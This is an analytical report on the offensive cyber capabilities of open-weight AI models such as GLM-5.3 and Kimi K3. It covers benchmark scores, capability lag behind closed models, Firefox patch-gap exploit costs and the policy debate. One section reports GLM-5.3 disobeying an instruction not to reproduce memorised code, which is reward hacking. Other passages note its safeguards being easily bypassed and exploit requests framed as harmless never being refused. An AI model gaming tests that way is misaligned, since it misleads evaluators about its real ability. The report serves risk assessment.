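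CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 with its refusal training in place. The model refused most of 30 plainly malicious cyber requests but never refused any of ten exploit-building tasks presented without a malicious purpose.

### Kimi K3

Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to complete "The Last Ones" in tests published by AISI or CAISI. Its weights were not yet public when AISI and CAISI tested it, and Moonshot's hosting of the model limited the two institutes to a small selection of tests. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence.

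*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2 and the most capable US models, without naming the US models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the exact ExploitBench scores from the institutes' chart.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
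| Flaws on which the model could run any code it liked | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on the range | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Range runs completed | 1 of 10 | None reported | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

The institutes conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone gives it network access and directs it to do so. This is a stronger finding than any they reported for GLM-5.2, but it does not meet OpenAI's criterion for whole operations, which specifies reasonably hardened targets.

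Kimi K3 completed the range in one of ten runs, so its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The other nine runs averaged about 15 steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that GPT-5.5 completed the same range in three of ten runs and a later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six. Ten runs per model are too few to tell whether GPT-5.5 succeeds more often than Kimi K3, but the later Mythos Preview probably does.

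Mythos, a closed model, was the first to complete the range, in April. An open-weight model first did so about three months later, though much less reliably than the newer version of Mythos.

The institutes show 95% confidence intervals for Kimi K3's ExploitBench results, whereas CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 gives standard errors, which are about half as wide. Kimi K3's interval for overall cyber ability is wider than the other models' because its score is based only on ExploitBench. Even this wider interval can't fully reflect how much better or worse the model might be at other skills.

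GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% in the joint assessment and 21.4% in CAISI's own report on the same test. This three-point gap is more than three times CAISI's reported standard error. The published error bars probably cover chance variation between runs but not differences in how the testers set up the benchmark, so scores from the two reports should not be ranked together. Kimi K3's eight-point lead over GLM-5.2 is more reliable because both scores come from the joint assessment.

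The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse on exploits than on general tests. Michael Kratsios, a science adviser to the US government, had accused Moonshot of distilling Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so training data made from Claude's answers would contain few answers to such requests. A model trained on that data could pick up Claude's general and programming skills without its skill at building exploits.

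This explanation is possible, but neither institute tested it, and the accusation comes from an official of a rival government. The Decoder thinks the test results support it because the closed models showed their full ability only with safeguards switched off. That is evidence that the filters hide a skill, but it doesn't show that Moonshot trained on what the filters let through.

Kimi K3 may have scored zero at the highest level simply because it is less capable than Mythos. When Cheng and colleagues first ran ExploitBench in the spring, Mythos was the only model that gained full control of a target with the standard tools. A model a few months behind it would be expected to score zero there, however its developer trained it. Testing for distillation would require comparing Kimi K3 with an open model of similar general ability whose training data is known.

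Kimi K3 has no measured threshold lag, because the joint assessment names no closed model that it matched and AISI had not run it on the 70 narrow tasks. AISI said in July that it intended to test Kimi K3 in the same way as GLM-5.2 once the weights were public, but by late October its blog listed no new study of the lag. Since Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on both tests they shared, it would probably match GPT-5.3-Codex on the narrow tasks too. That would not shorten the 131-day lag, because GLM-5.2 came out a month earlier.

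### Whether the lag has narrowed

AISI says the lag for open models has shortened to 4 to 7 months, from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. Other estimates from the same period fall in between, but they measure different things.

| Lag | Source | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 10 months | AISI, open models released January to September 2025 | AISI's internal cyber tests |
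| 4 months | AISI, December 2025 | General tests in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index |
| At most 8 months | AISI, December 2025 | METR's tasks, mostly in software and AI engineering |
| 5.7 months | Lyptus Research, spring 2026 | 291 offensive security tasks |
| 4 to 7 months | AISI, July 2026 | Narrow cyber tasks and a cyber range |
| 4 months | CAISI, July 2026 | Exploit building and capture-the-flag exercises |

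AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* calculated the two December figures, often quoted together as 4 to 8 months, from other organisations' data on general ability. They are not cyber estimates, so the drop from 8 months in December to 7 in July is not a trend.

AISI offered two possible reasons why open models' lag was twice as long on METR's tasks as on the index. Developers might tune open models for well-known benchmarks, or the models might struggle more with long tasks. In July, half a year later, GLM-5.2 had a lag of four months on short cyber tasks and nearly seven on the long attack. AISI's cyber tests are private, so tuning for the benchmark can't easily explain that difference, and task length is the better explanation.

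Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, produced the 5.7-month cyber estimate by comparing models' time horizons instead of their success rates. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. Ten security professionals took part in the testing. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex had the longest horizons, about three hours with a budget of two million tokens.

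Lyptus also found that the frontier's horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. The open models' lag happens to be the same length, so the best of them would have had a horizon about half as long as the frontier's, or about an hour and a half.

Time horizons depend heavily on the token budget. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3-Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours when Lyptus gave it ten million tokens instead of two million. If an open model gained less from the extra tokens, its lag would be longer at the higher budget. AISI checked GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro at 50 million tokens and found no such change, but Lyptus had tested earlier open models.

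Only AISI's two cyber estimates are similar enough to compare. They provide only moderate evidence that the lag has narrowed, because the ranges overlap between six and seven months, AISI has not published the individual results behind the 2025 figure, and the 2026 figure comes from two models. The lower end of the 2026 range, four months, depends on GLM-5.2 alone, though CAISI's assessment supports it. If Z.ai had released the same model in August, the lag would have been six months.

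These figures measure how long ago frontier models passed the level that open models have now reached. By the time GLM-5.2 matched the February models, closed models had already made one of the largest jumps AISI had ever recorded, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. AISI says its result does not predict whether open models will repeat that jump. If they did so with a lag of 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model would reach Mythos Preview's level between August and November 2026.

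## GLM-5.3 compared with Claude Mythos

GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, came close to Claude Mythos Preview in August 2026, at the start of the period that a lag of 4 to 7 months would predict. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August and released the weights about two weeks later. GLM-5.3 does almost as well in tests of exploit building as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public less than five months earlier, largely because of its ability to build exploits. GLM-5.3 is clearly weaker than Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and even further behind GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical in cybersecurity.

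Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start, and how long it lasts depends on how far cheaper models lag behind. Anthropic's study *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that defenders with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

Z.ai was also worried about how good GLM-5.3 was at finding and exploiting flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks for this reason, giving only selected security partners access while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) quotes Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, as saying he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly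 delayed an open release for safety reasons. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model once the weights were released.

### Two months of further training

Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, lists 753 billion parameters for the model, while eWeek gives 700 billion. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* also gives 753 billion and adds that the model uses 40 billion of them for each token. At one byte per parameter, the full model fills about 750 gigabytes of memory, so most users will rent it. Z.ai charges $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $125 for Mythos Preview.

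Pretraining teaches a base model to predict text by training it on very large amounts of text, and post-training then teaches it to carry out tasks. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes all of its gains to post-training.

Most of this was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. According to DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai reused the method it had used for GLM-5.2, with a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces. Its staff could not build enough of these, so it had AI agents build them. A separate agent graded the attempts, and its grades counted only if it also accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one. Z.ai split the records of long attempts into shorter segments so that the model could learn from long tasks too.

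Z.ai calls the cyber ability "emergent" in the model card and says that it developed faster than expected. Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities, but according to DeepLearning.AI, the surprise was how much better the model became at exploiting them.

GLM-5.3 came out 59 days after GLM-5.2, and by Z.ai's figures it more than doubled the older model's score on one exploit benchmark and more than tripled it on another. Government testers who assessed GLM-5.2 in July measured only the model as released. The few groups with Z.ai's data, staff and computing power could use it as a starting point for something much more capable, which supports OpenAI's view that tests of open-weight models should include further training.

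### What the three benchmarks measure

Z.ai reported results on three cyber benchmarks, which test successive parts of the work of attacking software.

CyberGym has 1,507 tasks based on known flaws in open-source programs. In its main form, the model receives the source code and a description of the flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it, usually by crashing the program. A crash is evidence that a flaw exists, but an attack requires much more. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) cites a result from the original CyberGym paper in which models searching for new flaws caused 759 crashes. Human review confirmed nine previously unknown vulnerabilities among them, or about one for every 84 crashes.

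ExploitBench, which CAISI had also used on GLM-5.2, gives partial credit for each stage of building an exploit, so a model can score points without running code of its own choosing.

ExploitGym starts from known flaws, as CyberGym does, but is stricter because it counts only working exploits. Z.ai used 869 tasks and reported how many each model solved within two hours and within six hours.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Mythos 5 |
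|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 78.1% | 83.6% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 40.0% | 76.5% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, two hours | 29 | 105 | 80 | 216 | 181 |
| ExploitGym, six hours | 39 | 130 | 120 | 293 | 247 |

Sources disagree about which Claude model produced the scores in the last column. eWeek attributes them to Mythos 5, while Z.ai's model card labels them Fable 5, which Anthropic sells with filters against advanced cyber requests. Mythos 5 is more plausible, because a filtered model would be unlikely to do so well at building exploits.

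### Why GLM-5.3 ties on one test and trails on the others

GLM-5.3 scores 0.7 percentage points higher than Mythos 5 on CyberGym, a difference of about 11 tasks out of 1,507. The margin of error on the difference is about 2.6 points, so the two models are statistically tied.

GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos can tie on CyberGym and still differ greatly at exploitation, partly because CyberGym no longer separates strong models well. All five models in the table score between 77% and 85%. GLM-5.2 is within a point of Opus 4.8 on CyberGym, but Opus 4.8 solved three times as many ExploitGym tasks in six hours.

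The other reason is that an exploit requires many steps after the crash, and small weaknesses at each step add up. If building an exploit took six steps, and one model were 90% as likely as another to get each step right, it would complete about 53% as many exploits (0.9⁶). GLM-5.3 solved 130 ExploitGym tasks to Mythos 5's 247, which is also about 53%. The example is hypothetical, but it shows that models can differ greatly in finished exploits without differing greatly in any single skill.

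Z.ai's time limits on ExploitGym complicate some comparisons because they depend on how fast each model produces text. Z.ai assumed 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3, so GLM-5.3 could write almost three times as much in the same period. Speed explains only part of GLM-5.3's lead, because GLM-5.3 solved 105 tasks in two hours, when it could write at most about 830,000 tokens, while Kimi K3 solved 70 in six hours, when it could write about 860,000.

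Z.ai scored GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench by combining the stages the model reached in three attempts at each flaw, which produces a higher score than averaging the attempts. The figures for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 match those in the joint British and American assessment of July, so Z.ai probably took them from there. If the two institutes behind that assessment scored the test differently from Z.ai, the comparison may overstate GLM-5.3's performance relative to the other two models.

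### Anthropic's comparison with Mythos Preview

Fasano and colleagues tested GLM-5.3 against Mythos Preview. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56. The 410 attempts are consistent with ten at each of the 41 flaws.

Anthropic also used a private benchmark called Binary Exploitation, on which a model succeeds only if it takes full control of what the target program does next. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of 100 randomly chosen tasks. *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Tom's Hardware) reports 6% for Mythos Preview and zero for two other open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 also scored zero.

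Earlier results for Mythos Preview allow two rougher comparisons with Z.ai's figures. The first two rows of the table come from Anthropic's tests, and the other two combine results from different testers.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | 50 of 410 attempts (12%) | 56 of 410 attempts (14%) |
| Binary Exploitation | 4% | 6% |
| ExploitBench, credit for all stages | 54.4% (Z.ai) | 57.2% (CAISI, July) |
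| ExploitGym | 130 of 869 tasks (15%) | 157 of 898 tasks (17%) |

GLM-5.3 is slightly behind Claude Mythos in every row. On Anthropic's ExploitBench test, the gap is 1.5 percentage points and the margin of error is about five points, so the two models could well be equal. The margin is larger if repeated attempts at the same flaw tend to succeed or fail together. The number of successful attempts also doesn't show how many of the 41 flaws each model can exploit at all, because a few easy flaws could account for most of the successes.

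The Binary Exploitation scores are too low to separate the models reliably. A model with a true success rate of 3% would score zero on 100 tasks about one time in 20, so Kimi K3's score of zero doesn't prove it is worse than GLM-5.3. ExploitBench and ExploitGym provide stronger evidence that GLM-5.3 has moved ahead of other open models.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells only closed models. It has argued for stricter governance of AI, and a dangerous Chinese open-weight model helps that argument. But the same result weakens Anthropic's claim to have a model that nobody else can match, so its commercial interests don't all favour exaggerating GLM-5.3's ability. More importantly, Z.ai's own figures put GLM-5.3 about as far from Mythos Preview as Anthropic's do. Z.ai has reasons to promote its model too, but the two companies used different tests and settings.

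In a separate exercise, Anthropic's researchers worked with GLM-5.3 to look for unknown software flaws. Kumari reports that in one session the model found several in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read files on the computer of anyone who opened a malicious page. The researchers also found exploitable flaws in wireless and graphics drivers and in the software of network devices. These sessions are closer to real attacks than benchmarks are, but they are weaker evidence of what the model can do alone, because experts chose the targets and could guide the work.

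The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, which has 320 billion parameters, also built a working exploit from two known flaws, one of them recently disclosed in Chrome. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of model time, and cost $20.40.

Anthropic also found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in most simulated tests but failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models.

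### Four months behind, or six to seven

In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far and estimated that it trailed the leading US systems by around four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Four months before GLM-5.3's release was late April, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both came out that month. The estimate from CAISI, which doesn't sell models, is therefore consistent with Anthropic's comparison.

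Epoch AI found a longer lag. Its *Open-weight models* page lists a 16 October finding that GLM-5.3 is the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index but trails the closed frontier by 6 to 7 months.

The index is a modified version of Epoch AI's general capability index and combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit building. The method resembles the one CAISI used for GLM-5.2, but it uses scores on whole benchmarks instead of individual tasks, and it gives each benchmark a slope (how quickly scores rise as models improve) as well as a difficulty.

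*Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))*

The calculation adjusts for difficulty, so 54% on a hard benchmark can indicate more ability than 84% on an easy one. Like CAISI's single score, the index can't show whether a model is better at some skills than others.

If Epoch AI counts from GLM-5.3's announcement or release, its estimate points to January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. Epoch AI and CAISI could both be right, though they seem to disagree, if GLM-5.3's capability falls between that of the February models and Mythos Preview. The frontier rose abruptly in April, when Epoch AI found Mythos Preview to be about seven months ahead of the trend, so a score between the two levels could be dated to either February or April. GLM-5.3 came 6.2 to 6.7 months after GPT-5.3-Codex, one of the February models, and 4.2 to 4.7 months after Mythos Preview,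 depending on whether one uses GLM-5.3's announcement or its release.

GLM-5.3 did not shorten the lag by either estimate. CAISI had also put GLM-5.2 four months behind, and AISI had measured a lag of 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. But the frontier had since made an unusually large jump, and GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, made most of the same jump, at least in exploit building, without falling further behind. It did so sooner than the 6 to 12 months that Cheng and colleagues had predicted in May.

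### Attacks with many steps

None of these results shows whether GLM-5.3 can carry out a whole attack on a network, which was GLM-5.2's weakest task. The best evidence on this comes from Irregular.

Irregular tested the released version of GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks modelled on real incidents. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, explains that the model had to choose a route, carry out steps that depended on one another, and recover when an approach failed. It completed three of the 13 attacks at least once and refused none. In those three, it moved across several machines and retrieved the target data. This was Irregular's strongest result for an open-weight model and a clear improvement on GLM-5.2, which had solved none of the firm's multi-stage attacks.

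Closed models do far better. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, and Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* mentions another result of 12 out of 12. The scenario sets were not identical, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the difference between 23% and 90% is too large to be explained by chance alone.

Irregular saw closed models begin a similar progression with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. If GLM-5.3 is starting that progression now, its lag on long attacks could be up to eight months. This is a rough upper estimate, because Irregular does not say that GLM-5.3 equals GPT-5.2. A lag that long would fit the earlier pattern, in which GLM-5.2 trailed by more on AISI's long attack than on short tasks.

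Irregular also looked at how GLM-5.3 reached its answers. In one set of tests, the researchers planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs they examined, code that the model reconstructed from memory contributed to the answer. A model that remembers the original code can notice a planted flaw by comparing the two versions. In some runs the remembered code provided an early clue, and in others it only supported a conclusion the model had already reached.

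Those tests did not forbid using remembered code. In separate tests, Irregular explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so word for word and got the right answers that way. Irregular classes this as reward hacking, which means getting the expected result by bypassing a restriction that the test depends on.

A model can score well on these tests by remembering the corrected version of a known flaw. Undiscovered flaws have no corrected version, so the scores can overstate its ability to find new ones. Z.ai restricted internet access in its own cyber tests to prevent cheating, but this doesn't stop a model from using what it learned in training. Irregular has seen closed models rely on memory in the same way, so memory probably distorts the absolute scores more than the comparison between GLM-5.3 and its rivals.

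### Which OpenAI level the evidence fits

GLM-5.3 fits OpenAI's High level for cyber capability. It builds complete exploits for flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and Epoch AI later had it turn published Firefox fixes into working exploits before users received the update. The evidence that it can automate whole operations is weaker, because it failed 10 of Irregular's 13 scenarios.

Readers who find the evidence that GLM-5.2 reached High too thin can use GLM-5.3, for which the evidence is stronger. The threshold lag is then just under seven months instead of 131 days.

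GLM-5.3's exploit skills are unlikely to be enough for a Critical rating. The best argument for this is that OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical, even though Sol is well ahead of GLM-5.3 on both exploit benchmarks.

GLM-5.3's parity with Mythos Preview doesn't show that it has reached a frontier developer's cyber threshold, because Mythos Preview has no formal cyber rating from Anthropic or OpenAI. Mythos 5 has none either, and GLM-5.3 is 24 points behind it on ExploitBench. GPT-6 Astra is the only one of the three comparison models with a Critical rating, and Irregular's scenarios suggest that GLM-5.3 is far behind it.

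Anthropic's sessions with GLM-5.3 resemble the expert-led search for unknown flaws that led to Astra's rating. But a Critical rating requires a model to find and exploit such flaws without human help, across many hardened critical systems. Working alongside researchers, GLM-5.3 produced one browser exploit and found some flaws in drivers and device software, which falls well short of that threshold.

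None of the four outside assessors has claimed that an open-weight model reaches the Critical threshold. According to DeepLearning.AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3's launch by warning that open models with cyber skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". His warning is about harm, which a model at the High threshold could cause without reaching Critical.

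### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the newer DeepSeek models

Later open-weight models have not yet shortened the lag. DeepSeek's updated V4-Pro, which Z.ai's model card lists as V4-Pro-0813, matched the closed models on CyberGym with 83.3%, but such a score on that benchmark is weak evidence of exploitation ability. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored zero on Anthropic's Binary Exploitation tasks.

Moonshot limited the cyber ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, the company removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and practice environments, and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would extend the frontier of cyber capability.

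On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without the restrictions. The filtering doubled the failure rate, but the model kept most of its ability and still did better than its predecessor. General coding skill probably accounts for much of the remaining ability. Nobody outside Moonshot has verified these scores, and without a closed model's result on the same test, they can't be used to estimate how far K3.1 Pro is behind closed models.

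Filtering may also be easier to undo in an open-weight model than Moonshot's figures suggest. Z.ai more than doubled GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score through post-training alone, and other groups could train K3.1 Pro on the kind of cyber tasks Moonshot left out. Measuring how much ability that restores, and at what cost, would require a worst-case study like OpenAI's on gpt-oss.

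## What an attack with an open-weight model costs

A cyber benchmark usually gives a model a known flaw in a program prepared for the test. A real attacker faces the current version of the software, with its defences on and most known flaws repaired. In October 2026, Epoch AI tried GLM-5.3 on current versions of Firefox and Chrome. The model broke into every Firefox version tested but never got into Chrome.

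### From a published fix to a working attack

Firefox is open source, so when its developer, Mozilla, fixes a security flaw, the fix often appears in public code before users have the update. During this period, known as the patch gap, anyone who understands the fix can work out the flaw in the version users are still running. In the past, few attackers could exploit the gap because doing so took a lot of time and expertise.

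*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of GLM-5.3 on the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. For each version, the model had up to 48 hours and only the information public on the release date. For all six, it built a web page that read a file from a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker. The visitor only had to load the page. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and each version cost about $1,000 in compute.

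Mozilla now releases an update every week. If an attacker takes two days to build an exploit from a fix due in the next update, the exploit would work for about five days, and longer against people who are slow to install the update.

For the most recent versions of the browser, the published fixes were not enough, and GLM-5.3 also had to use a separate, unpublished flaw to get past the remaining protections. The Russian news report *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) adds that the model rediscovered this flaw in every case. Epoch AI reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. Because several of the attacks relied on this flaw, the six successes are not independent evidence, and the next version may be harder to attack.

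In June, Anthropic had tested Mythos Preview on the same kind of work, and *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports 8 working exploits from 18 Firefox patches (44%). GLM-5.3's perfect record doesn't show that it is the better model, because Epoch AI counted successes per release rather than per patch, and GLM-5.3 could choose which of the upcoming fixes to work from. At a 44% success rate, a model with five fixes to choose from would exploit at least one about 95% of the time (1 − 0.556⁵), assuming the chances are independent.

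Keeping source code private gives limited protection. Mythos Preview also built 8 complete exploit chains from 21 patches to the core of Windows, without the source code. Epoch AI has not tried this with an open-weight model.

Similar attacks on Chrome failed, even though Epoch AI spent around $100,000 on compute. GLM-5.3 had built some complete exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine on ExploitBench, but that benchmark covers only the engine. To read a visitor's files, an attacker must also escape the isolated process in which the browser runs web pages. The unpublished flaw made this possible in Firefox, and GLM-5.3 may have found no equivalent in Chrome. Ament and colleagues warn that the failure is not strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better prompts or a more capable open-weight model might succeed.

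### The $1,000 and the $100,000

Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, mostly on building a realistic offline environment and running preliminary tests. The $1,000 is the cost of one more attack for a group that has already done this work.

An attacker would have to pay for at least some of the preparation, but could spread it over many attacks:

*Average cost per release = (preparation + $1,000 × number of releases) ÷ number of releases*

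If preparation cost $94,000, the average cost per release is about $16,700 over six releases and $2,800 over a year of weekly releases. An attacker might spend less, because part of Epoch AI's spending went on research questions that an attacker could ignore, and someone who got a finished set-up from others would avoid most of the expense. An attacker might also spend more, because the total covers only payments for using models, not the time of the seven people credited with the work, and an attacker would also have to lure victims to the page without being noticed.

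Ament and colleagues say they designed the set-up to mimic an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. That description fits the 48 hours in which the model worked alone much better than the preparation. A novice with $1,000 and a copy of GLM-5.3 could not have repeated the experiment from scratch. An organised criminal group probably could have, and $100,000 is a modest sum for a repeatable way into a browser with 200 million users.

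Even $1,000 is a large budget compared with those of most tests, and about 22 times the cost that AISI calculated for one full run of GLM-5.2 on its simulated network. Testers who spend only a few dollars on tokens for a cheap model may therefore miss abilities that an attacker could easily afford to draw out.

### How the result compares with High and Critical

The Firefox attacks are the most direct public evidence that GLM-5.3 meets one of OpenAI's two criteria for High capability in cyber, which is automating the discovery and exploitation of important flaws. The model attacked the current version of Firefox, a widely used program, and worked without human help once the experiment began.

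Starting from a published fix is easier than finding a flaw unaided, because the fix shows where the flaw was. If GLM-5.3 had used only published fixes, the experiment would have shown much more about its ability to exploit flaws than about its ability to find them. But the model also found an unpublished flaw in a large real program and exploited it as one stage of a longer attack, which is some evidence that it can find flaws itself. The small models in AISLE's first study did considerably less, since they recognised a flaw in a function someone had selected for them.

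The experiment did not test the other criterion, automating whole operations. People chose the target and built the environment, and the work ended when the page could read a file.

Using one unpublished flaw in one browser, together with published fixes, falls well short of a Critical rating. The failure against Chrome is also evidence against that rating, but only moderate evidence, because a different set-up might have worked.

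### Two simulated company networks

A browser exploit gives an attacker a way in, but many attacks on companies also require moving through a network afterwards. Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, tested this step in November 2026 on two simulated company networks it had built. It compared an open-weight DeepSeek model with GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, a version of GPT-6 Sol that OpenAI provides only to approved partners.

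On one network, the model had to break in through a public website. On the other, it had to compromise one company to reach another company's systems. Mediafax, a Romanian news outlet, and The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* both summarise the results from a report in WIRED. The second-to-last row in this table is calculated by assuming that the overall score is the simple average of the scores on the two networks.

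| Measure | GPT-6 Sol Daybreak | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives completed, average of both networks | 81% | 73% |
| Two-company network | 27 of 31 (87%) | 21 of 31 (68%) |
| Public-website network, calculated | About 75% | About 78% |
| Token cost per attempt | $17 to $46 | $2 to $3 |

The eight-point gap is an average of two quite different results. DeepSeek roughly tied with the OpenAI model on the network with the public website and trailed by 19 points on the more complex one. That fits the pattern in the British institute's tests and in Irregular's, where open-weight models fell further behind as attacks grew longer. But 31 objectives is a small sample. If the objectives were independent, the margin of error on a 19-point difference would be about 20 points. It is probably wider, because objectives in a network attack usually depend on earlier ones.

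One attempt with GPT-6 Sol costs as much as 6 to 23 attempts with DeepSeek. Vals's chief executive, Rayan Krishnan, points out that this is a strong reason for someone testing their own network to use the cheaper model. An attacker on a live network gains less from extra attempts, because each failure may alert the defenders.

The test does not give a lag or a threshold lag. Mediafax and The Geek call the open-weight model "DeepSeek" without saying which of the company's recent models it was.

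GPT-6 Sol may also not have been the best closed model for the job. In the previous generation, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, approved users could get either GPT-5.6 Sol or the specialised GPT-5.6 Cyber, which was better at finding serious unknown flaws. The GPT-6 family also includes stronger models than Sol, so a near-tie with Sol is not evidence that DeepSeek has reached Critical.

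The gap was wider on some other simulated networks, including Irregular's, where GLM-5.3 was far behind GPT-6 Astra. The consultancy Booz Allen scored models on the actions its network logs confirmed. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* gives scores of 80 for Claude Mythos, 46 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 38 for the open-weight Kimi K3. Only Mythos broke in without a stolen employee credential. The ranking did not hold once Booz Allen added a cheap piece of software, so it applies only to the original set-up. All three tests put an open-weight model behind the best closed one, and the size of the gap seems to depend on the network and on which closed model the testers chose.

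### The dispute over an open-weight Mythos

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in the autumn of 2026 that open-weight models had not caused a wave of damage. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview and its weights had been public for over a month, but there was little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April. He did expect more security incidents, but as an acceleration of an existing problem.

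Lambert was responding to much more pessimistic forecasts. In April the podcast host Rob Wiblin had said it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic had written that the spread of such capabilities could have severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security. Lambert thought such language had persuaded the US government to see the model as a cyber weapon. He had not dismissed the danger himself. In April, Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* treated an open-weight Mythos as a harder case than earlier scares about open models, where the risks were more hypothetical.

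Five major security incidents became public between 16 and 23 October, in what security specialists called Black October. The most widely discussed was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP that could let an attacker take control of a server remotely. PHP is the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. In the same week, GitLab, a service for storing and managing code, fixed a flaw with the highest possible severity score.

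Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stands by his argument but says he is nervous about it. He now thinks "fine" may be the wrong word for the expensive, forced change he expects in how the industry works with software. He also gives more credit to people in AI safety who predicted a period of instability but not catastrophe.

He doesn't go further mainly because an exploit is only one part of an attack. He cites Epoch AI's Firefox result, where a hacker would still have to plant the malicious page where people will visit it. He also reads reports of overstretched incident responders as a sign that the system is working, because more people are repairing software. A suspected theft of billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance did not change his mind, because crypto companies were often hacked before these models existed.

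Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* reaches a similar position by considering which AI risks society can wait to address until they cause harm. It argues that criminals who hack people with open-weight models might cause billions of dollars in damage, but that the damage would be visible and society could respond afterwards. A later response would do little for the victims, and the argument assumes that no single attack would do harm so large that it is hard to reverse.

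The strongest opposing argument concerns privacy more than skill. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that attackers had held back from using closed models because the providers keep logs, which can later expose an attacker's methods and targets. GLM-5.2 removed that risk because anyone with eight data-centre chips can run it privately. Saxe expected an underground market in access to such models and predicted that attackers would probably begin automating their work in earnest before the end of 2026. But he opposed tighter restrictions on closed models and thought that keeping Mythos from most defenders was a mistake.

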